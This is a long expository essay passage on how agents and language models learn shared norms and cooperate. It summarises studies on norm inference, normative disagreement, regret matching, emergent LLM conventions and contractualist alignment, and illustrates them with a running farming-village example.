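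The classifiers amplified whatever pattern of planting and punishing happened to appear early in training. Some groups therefore settled on blue, although every agent would have preferred red or green. An outsider could not have deduced this rule from all the agents' tastes, but could have learned it by watching whom the agents punished.

This way of learning depends on seeing enough punishments. When agents in the pollution game learned only from the punishments they saw themselves, they did better than agents without classifiers but worse than those with the public record. Their classifiers also had to stop training partway through, because otherwise the group's rewards rose and then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Once a group has suppressed an act, the classifiers stop getting examples of it and may stop classifying it as wrong. Or they may learn from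 stray punishments of cooperating agents.

An apparent punishment can be ambiguous too. Agents in these games sometimes fired at a rival only to get to a berry first, and these shots were recorded as disapproval. If the milk buyer stops coming after the fence goes up, the farmer may think he is punishing her when he has stopped because he bought a cow.

These agents need to know much less at the start than the orchard learner does, but they need far more experience. Their classifiers were frozen after 50 million steps, while the orchard learner had 300 steps. Neither figure helps much in estimating how long a person would take, because people who arrive in a village already have a lifetime of experience of what villages punish.

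### Finding out whom the group obeys

If a village has a chief or a council that everyone obeys, a newcomer can skip most of this inference. She needs to find out which institution people obey and then ask it. Sarkar and colleagues built a "normative module" to help an agent based on GPT-4 identify which institution others obey.

Before the agent acts, the module has it predict whether the community and each institution would criticise the action. The module gives every institution a weight, and lowers the weight of those whose verdicts don't match the community's. For example, if two chiefs start with equal weights and the module halves a chief's weight after each mismatch, a chief who always matches the community will have eight times the weight of one who has failed to match it three times.

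The researchers tested this in Skymeadow, a simulated farming village where one or more chiefs announced which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers followed a script, and the newcomer was told only to be a good citizen. In one experiment, the single chief called for apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With one other villager, the newcomer still tended to follow the chief. With five, a newcomer with the module almost entirely stopped picking apples, while one without it still picked many. In the other experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chiefs. The newcomer with the module followed that chief at least 90 per cent of the time in every version. The one without it often failed to, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

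In a sample conversation, the villagers complain that the chief's call for apples neglects the elders' teaching about growing a variety of fruit. All four then pick bananas. A newcomer who relied on their stated reasons would have picked something else.

These results are encouraging but limited. Sarkar and colleagues repeated each trial only three times, and the villagers always agreed on whom to obey. The newcomer also chose from a short list of chiefs, whereas in a real valley the farmer might have to notice that people who never mention the parish council do whatever the vet says.

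### Language models as newcomers

More recent work gives language models less help. In *NormGym*, a newcomer moves around places like a café or a clothes shop with five to nine scripted agents, all subject to one hidden norm. There are 50 norms, such as which door to leave by, which way to walk round the room or what shape of queue to form. The researchers made them arbitrary so that a model couldn't guess them from what it already knew about cafés. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them, visible to everyone.

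The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. It must then use its final belief about the norm to complete new tasks, sometimes in a different building. The researchers designed the tasks so that taking the shortest route would break the norm. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best finished its task without breaking the norm 55.3 per cent of the time.

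The models sometimes changed their behaviour after they were punished themselves, but they learned little from watching others obey or get punished. They therefore missed most of the benefit of a shared norm. If there are eight agents in the café, including a newcomer, and each breaks the rule equally often, a newcomer that learns only from its own punishments ignores seven-eighths of the evidence. It also has to keep misbehaving to learn. Extra training improved the models somewhat, but hardly helped them learn from others.

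They can also learn too much, as the orchard learner did. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer sees other agents' reasoning in a debate only if it follows the community's hidden norm. Newcomers that followed the norm better gave more accurate answers as a result. But the language models also copied behaviours unrelated to the norm, even when this carried an explicit penalty. How much a model copied depended on how well it followed norms, so the copying may be a side effect of the same ability.

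### When only some people share the rule

All these learners assume that there is one rule to find, which can lead them to a wrong conclusion when there isn't. In the apple example, suppose two villagers think it is wrong to take apples from other people's land and never do, while a third sees nothing wrong with it and always takes them. Each apple left multiplies the odds of a norm by 1.86, and each apple taken multiplies them by 0.68. When all three have passed a tree once, the odds have risen by a factor of about 2.4. After seven rounds, the learner assigns a probability of more than 95 per cent to everyone following the norm, even though the third villager has taken an apple every time.

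If two villagers take apples and a third leaves them, the odds of a norm against taking apples fall each time a villager takes some, and the learner concludes that there is no norm. It then fails to predict that the third villager will object. It has averaged over people who disagree, so it is wrong about whoever is in the minority. It could avoid this by allowing each villager a different rule, but then it could no longer pool evidence from all of them.

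### Two fair neighbours who fail to cooperate

People can also agree that they should be fair but disagree about what fairness means. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) studies agents that want to cooperate but have different principles for choosing how.

Suppose the farmer and the tractor owner want to hire a baling crew, which will come only if both book the same day. Monday is worth 4 to her and 1 to him. Thursday is worth 2 to each. She believes that neighbours should choose the day with the highest total value, so she books Monday. He believes that they should choose the day that is best for whoever gets less, so he books Thursday. Because they book different days, the crew doesn't come and both get 0.

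Each seems to have picked a principle that suits them, but swapping principles out of generosity would leave them no better off, because she would then book Thursday and he would book Monday. A third reasonable principle is to maximise the product of their two gains, which they would do by tossing a coin. That gives them average gains of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either day alone.

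The two of them know exactly what each day is worth to the other. So an agent may know another's utility function completely and still need to know which deals it accepts as fair. Learning the other's principle doesn't guarantee agreement either, because if each went along with the other's, they would again book different days.

Impartial principles do rule out some deals. If one deal gave her 15 and him 10, and another gave her 1 and him 11, no impartial principle would favour the second. In a symmetric game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, a fair coin toss satisfies all the usual principles. Disagreement is a problem mainly where people's positions differ, as those of a field's owner and someone who walks across it generally do.

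Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they typically cooperated. In games like the baling problem, pairs with the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different principles did much worse.

In one of the games, a disagreement can turn into a feud. Two players can collect a coin together, which gives the highest total reward but benefits one more than the other. Each can also collect coins of its own colour by itself. An agent that cares about equality thinks the player who gains less from the joint coins should sometimes take one of its own. An agent that cares only about the total sees this as cheating and punishes the other player by reducing that player's reward as much as it can.

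### Agents that can change their norms

To prevent this, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of principles they were willing to follow. If an agent notices that its partner is following a different principle, it picks again from its own list. It punishes the partner only if it detects cheating. In the baling example, if both neighbours had both principles on their lists and picked at random after each failure, they would have a 50% chance of matching on each new attempt. In the experiments, this method made agents cooperate much more. In the repeated version of the baling problem, they failed only when their lists had nothing in common.

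However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If the farmer will accept either principle and the tractor owner only his own, they always end up on Thursday, which benefits him. The farmer would benefit in the same way if their roles were reversed, but if both are stubborn, they get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues prove that better design can't remove this conflict completely. Suppose the players follow different principles, and each plays its part in a different equilibrium. Each player then gets at most the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria. Of the neighbours, she gets at most 2 and he gets at most 1, which is no better for her than Thursday and worse for him. An agent that reliably does better against partners with other principles is not playing an equilibrium strategy, so some partner can exploit it.

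The experiments used small games and agents that knew each other's rewards. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell whether a partner was cheating or following different principles. For example, the tractor owner might say he cares about the worse off when he simply prefers Thursdays.

### What a shared norm leaves open

Suppose the valley does let owners close a path if they open another nearby, and the farmer has correctly learned this rule. She still doesn't know which new route her neighbours would like best, because the rule allows many. She also doesn't know who will follow the rule when it is burdensome. In the orchard, breaking a norm carried a penalty of 1 and an apple was worth 1, so an agent was indifferent between taking a forbidden apple and leaving it. An agent that valued apples at 3 would have had good reason to take them, but an observer could have predicted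 this only by knowing the agent's tastes and how much it minded breaking rules.

She also has to judge who would punish a breach, and she can't learn much about that from the studies in this section. The orchard had no punishments, Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded their agents for punishing in line with the group, and the villagers of Skymeadow followed a script. In *NormGym*, every violation is penalised automatically. Real neighbours, like the buyers in the boycott model, decide for themselves whether a sanction is worth what they lose by imposing it. A newcomer who knows the rule perfectly may therefore be too timid in a village where nobody enforces it, or too bold where a single person does.

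Shared rules also don't cover every case. The farmer might leave the path open but put beehives beside it. The orchard learner could consider only the 68 norms on its list, and a classifier trained on berry planters wouldn't have learned how to judge beehives. People often handle such cases by asking what a rule is for. The hives are fine if the path rule exists so that people can get to the road, but they may not be if it exists so that people can enjoy the walk. Two neighbours who have always followed the same rule can give different answers, because until now their different views of its purpose made no difference. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that artificial agents should follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new norms when feasible and worth the trouble.

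If everyone in a village obeys its council, the farmer can ask the council about the bees instead of working out what each neighbour thinks. She learns from its answer how all her neighbours will classify the hives, including those who had no opinion before she asked. This works only as long as they keep obeying the council. If it allows the hives and the milk buyer's daughter gets stung, he may stop obeying it, and the farmer would then have to find out what he thinks.

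## Can agents cooperate with neither shared norms nor models of one another?

So far, the farmer has tried to predict the milk buyer's reaction before she acts. She could instead act, see how well it turns out for her, and adjust. If everyone in the valley did that, they might settle into a workable pattern without learning anything about each other's values.

### Learning from regret

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes a way for agents to cooperate without shared norms or models of one another, called regret matching. The same players repeat a game many times. Each has to know her own payoffs and see what everyone does, but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs or predict their next moves.

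After each round, a player considers the action she has just taken, *j*. For each alternative *k*, she goes back over all the rounds in which she chose *j* and calculates how much more she would have earned from *k* if everyone else had acted exactly as they did. She adds up these differences and divides by the number of rounds played so far, *t*:

*D*(*j*, *k*) = (1/*t*) × Σ [*u*(*k*, others' actions) − *u*(*j*, others' actions)]

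If the result is positive, it is her regret for not having played *k*. In the next round she switches to *k* with probability *D*(*j*, *k*)/*μ*, where *μ* is a constant large enough to leave some chance that she repeats *j*.

Suppose two carters meet every morning on a narrow lane. If both pull over to their left, or both to their right, they pass and each gets 1. Otherwise they block each other and get 0. On the first morning, the first carter goes left and the second goes right. Each would have gained 1 by choosing the other side, so if *μ* is 4, each switches the next morning with probability 1/4. They pass if exactly one switches, which has probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. Suppose only the first carter switches. The second has now gone right twice. Going left would have been better by 1 on the first morning and worse by 1 on the second, so he has no regret. The first carter has none either,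 so both keep to the right from then on.

The chance of repeating an action is essential. If both carters always switched sides when they had any regret, they would both switch every morning and never pass.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if everyone in a game uses regret matching, the frequencies of the different combinations of actions get arbitrarily close to the set of correlated equilibria. Play may keep moving near that set without settling on one equilibrium. The players don't need an outside signal such as a traffic light, because the history they have all seen coordinates them. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell present a variant in which a player uses only her own past actions and the payoffs she received. She doesn't even need to know how many other players there are.

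### Where other people's payoffs come back in

A Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently, without a common signal, is much harder to reach by trial and error. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a player's way of adjusting its strategy "uncoupled" if it doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no smooth, non-random process of this kind is sure to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has exactly one.

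One of their examples has three players, who could be a baker, a butcher and a cheesemaker choosing between the Tuesday and Saturday markets. The baker wants a different day from the butcher, the butcher from the cheesemaker, and the cheesemaker from the baker. If avoiding the other trader is worth 1 on either day, the only equilibrium is for all three to toss coins. If the cheesemaker instead gets 1.5 from a Tuesday without the baker and 1 from a Saturday without the baker, then in equilibrium the baker must choose Tuesday 60 per cent of the time, because only this makes the cheesemaker indifferent between the days (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1).

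The baker's own payoffs are the same in both cases, so if an uncoupled rule lets him stay at 60 per cent when that is right, it must also let him stay there when he should be at 50, as long as the other two are tossing coins. The same is true of the butcher and the cheesemaker. None of them corrects their own error directly, so they can only react to each other's errors, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that small errors then grow.

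There are ways around this result. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. Uncoupled processes also work in some families of games, such as two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But in those two-player games, each player can use her own payoffs to work out what the other wants.

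The players could also tell each other about their payoffs, but this might take a lot of communication. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How long to equilibrium?*, prove that if players start out knowing only their own payoffs, the communication they need to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. For a correlated equilibrium it grows only polynomially, according to Hart's summary in *Dynamics and Equilibria*. If the first amount doubled with each extra player and the second grew with the cube of the number of players, going from 10 players to 30 would multiply the first by about a million and the second by 27.

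Neighbours don't need a Nash equilibrium in particular, however. A correlated equilibrium would do, provided it is a good one.

### A blocked ditch and no regrets

The two farmers who share a ditch would reach a bad outcome. Whatever the other does, each farmer's payoff is 1 lower if she clears her half than if she doesn't. Her regret for clearing therefore equals the share of years in which she has cleared, and it can vanish only if she almost stops clearing. Suppose *μ* is 10 and both start by clearing. Each then has a 10 per cent chance per year of giving up, or an 88 per cent chance of giving up within twenty years. A farmer who has given up never regrets it, so both end up with a blocked ditch and a payoff of 0, when they could have had 1 each.

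Threats could have kept them both at work, but regret matching does not account for threats. It holds the other player's past actions fixed, so it ignores how she would have responded to a different choice. In the boycott model, a buyer who used this method would never punish the seller, because the buyer loses 35 by staying away if we take the seller's behaviour as given.

The farmer would make the same mistake with her fence. As long as the milk buyer keeps coming, she calculates that a fence would have made her 8 a year better off, because she assumes he would have come anyway. Eventually she builds it, and he leaves. Looking back at the years with the fence, she calculates that she would have been 8 a year worse off without it, because she assumes he would have stayed away anyway. By this calculation she has nothing to regret, although she has lost 12 a year overall.

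The variant that uses only received payoffs might save her from this. It estimates the value of a fence from years in which she had one, so if he leaves as soon as she builds it, the estimate includes the loss of his business. But she has to build the fence to find out. If he takes two years to leave, the method may attribute the loss to whatever she was doing by then. She could count a ten-year plan as a single action, which would give slow reactions time to appear, but each trial would then take ten years.

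The farmer would also need many trials. For a related but more complicated procedure, Hart and Mas-Colell show that a player's expected regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, whatever the others do. Cutting the regret to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. Two programs that trade thousands of times a day can play that many, but the farmer will probably build only one fence in her life.

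A player can also have low average regret despite a disastrous loss. Losing 1,000 once in 10,000 rounds lowers her average payoff by only 0.1, but if 1,000 was all she had, she can't play the remaining rounds. Learning by trial suits cases like the carters', where a mistake wastes a few minutes and both can try again the next day.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can also reach a convention without anyone announcing it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten, shuffled separately for each agent. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own last five games and weren't told that they belonged to a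 population.

The researchers ran this 20 to 40 times with each of four models. Populations of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each settled on a single letter by round 15, while Llama-2-70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter about as quickly.

In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents whose first game succeeded repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those whose first game failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Two carters who both switched after each failure would keep swapping sides, but these agents usually met someone new after a failure.

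No one could have predicted the group's choice by testing agents one at a time. Llama-3.1 had no significant preference between Q and M in its first game, but by its third it chose M 56 per cent of the time. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As agents met others who already favoured M, the small preference for M grew until the population tended to settle on it.

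Some of these conventions were fragile. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) with Llama-3-70B to 67 per cent with Llama-2-70B. Populations of Llama-3.1 abandoned their weaker letter without any such agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked identified the game as one against a single partner. The best strategy in that game is to stick with the first letter that works, which would prevent agreement in a population because different pairs would stick with different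 letters. They add that a few stubborn agents could not have overturned a convention if the models had been reproducing a memorised outcome. This is a good reply to the charge of memorisation, although training may still have taught the models to repeat what works.

In either case, the experiment provides little evidence about agents with different values. The agents were all copies of one model, no letter was worth more than another, and every agent was told in its prompt that a match was good for both players. So they faced one of Lewis's coordination problems.

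### Guessing what everyone would agree to

When trial and error would use too many resources, the farmer could use a rough model of her neighbours. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate such agreements using several methods, some that take little computation and some that are thorough, and choose among them according to how much accuracy each case needs.

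One simple method is universalisation, or asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Suppose ten herders share a field that can feed about ten cows. One extra cow does little harm, but ten extra would ruin the grass, so a herder who universalises doesn't add one. She has to know how much grazing the field can bear and that the others want it to survive, but she doesn't need to know anything about them as individuals. Levine and colleagues cite work in which this method showed promise for AI agents sharing a common resource.

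Imagining what would happen if everyone did the same works less well if people want different things. The farmer may imagine every owner in the valley closing the paths across their land, and conclude that people would lose some walks but could still reach the road. If she doesn't care about walks, she will find this acceptable even though the dog walker wouldn't. Without better information, she is likely to judge the imagined world by her own standard.

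Virtual bargaining is more thorough. The farmer imagines the negotiation that she and her neighbours would have about this particular fence and acts on its likely result. In the fullest form, she models each neighbour's interests and values, but she can also use a coarser form and fill the gaps with reasonable assumptions about people in general. She doesn't have to hold a meeting with her neighbours, but the result is only as good as what she knows or assumes about them.

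She also has to guess which deal they would consider fair, and a general assumption may help. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one example, the first proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and the second would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the higher total savings, $203 against $153, but the second has the higher product of the three groups' savings. When choosing by total and choosing by product favoured different options, people strongly preferred the one with the higher product. This happened in only about 17 per cent of randomly generated cases, so using the wrong rule would often make no difference.

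However, the participants were judging between other people, and might have been less even-handed about their own medical bills. They also knew exactly what each group would gain. Moore and colleagues point out that rules of this kind assume that utilities are "definable and known", but the farmer has difficulty establishing them.

A still simpler approach is to fix how much weight to give another person's interests and then maximise the weighted total. Suppose the fence is worth 8 to the farmer and leaves the milk buyer worse off by 10. If she counts his interests at half of hers, she builds it, because her gain of 8 exceeds half his loss, which is 5. He may infer that she gives him a weight below 0.8, and resent it. She can foresee his resentment only if she knows roughly how much the fence harms him. The method that takes the least effort is to apply a rule that came out of earlier bargaining,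 but a valley without shared norms has no such rules.

### When is it worth finding out more?

To choose between these methods, Levine and colleagues suggest multiplying together everyone's gains from an arrangement, compared with what they would have had without cooperating, and subtracting the cost of the method that found it. An agent picks the method with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*_N − *C*,

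where Δ*u*ᵢ is the gain to person *i* and *C* is the cost of the method, including any effort spent on asking people questions.

Suppose the farmer will put either a stile or a gate in her fence. She gains 7 from the stile and 6 from the gate. The milk buyer gains 4 from either, unless he has a bad knee, in which case he gains nothing from the stile. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he has a bad knee. The gate has a value of 6 × 4 = 24 in either case, and the stile has an expected value of 0.8 × 7 × 4 = 22.4, so if she has to decide now, she should choose the gate. If she found out about his knee first, she could choose the stile when he can climb and the gate when he can't, which would raise the expected value to 27.2. Asking him is therefore worthwhile if doing so reduces the expected value by less than 3.2.

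She can use the calculation to judge when a rough model is good enough, but she needs a rough model to start from. She has to have thought of his knee and have some idea how likely the problem is.

### Is there a fixed evaluation function to infer?

All these methods assume that the milk buyer has interests that exist before the farmer asks about them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, reject the idea that people act by maximising a utility function that a theorist can specify in advance. They propose that people complete patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person implicitly answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", using what they have learned over a lifetime in a culture. Tastes form and change in the process.

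The theory fits some facts that are hard to explain with a fixed ranking. Someone may welcome loud talk outdoors and resent it in a cinema. People often enforce norms consistently but struggle to explain them, and some norms, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, are hard to put into words. Leibo and colleagues also complain that models of rational choice depend on payoff numbers that researchers have little basis for choosing, even though small changes to them can reverse the results. The boycott model, for example, is sensitive to the discount factor.

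Leibo and colleagues don't deny that incentives affect behaviour, but they claim that pattern completion can explain the same effects more simply. If both theories fit everything the buyer does, though, watching him can't show which is true, just as it couldn't show whether he was pursuing goals or acting from habit.

If the theory is right, the farmer has to predict how the buyer will see both the situation and himself. He may think a fence is her own business when he sees himself as a customer, but an insult when he sees himself as the son of the man who laid out the path. He still judges her act in each role, so she can still infer an evaluation function, but it takes his role as an input as well as the situation. She can no longer assume that what she learned about him as a customer will hold when he sees himself as a son.

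This kind of prediction may be easy where roles are familiar and everyone has learned the same patterns. A stranger can guess how a customer will behave in a shop, for example, without knowing what that customer values. But the theory starts from people who have already absorbed a culture, so it helps least where neighbours have learned different ones. Leibo and colleagues also say that it mainly concerns behaviour towards strangers, and that other theories may be more useful for friends, families and colleagues. It may therefore be less useful for the farmer and the milk buyer, who have dealt with each other on Fridays for three years.

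Edelman and colleagues make a different objection. They accept that people have values, but argue that a ranking of outcomes records them poorly, because it shows what a person chooses and not why. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases. Economists have tried to fix this by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone then has to decide which conditions to exclude, and can't do so from the rankings.

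A reason can cover many cases at once. If ten yes-or-no features of a path might matter to the buyer, there are 1,024 possible paths and more than 500,000 pairs to compare. Knowing that "he wants to keep what his father built" settles a large share of those comparisons. Nobody could collect a ranking detailed enough to contain the same information.

Suppose the farmer knows only that the buyer prefers an open path to a closed one. The buyer may want a short way to the road, in which case he will accept another path of the same length. He may be attached to this path because it was his father's, and refuse a replacement. Or he may object because his brother expects him to, in which case she would do better to talk to the brother. His reason is harder for her to find out than his preference, and he may not be sure of it himself. But she can offer him a new path of the same length, and if he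 turns it down, she will know that he cares about more than the length of the walk.
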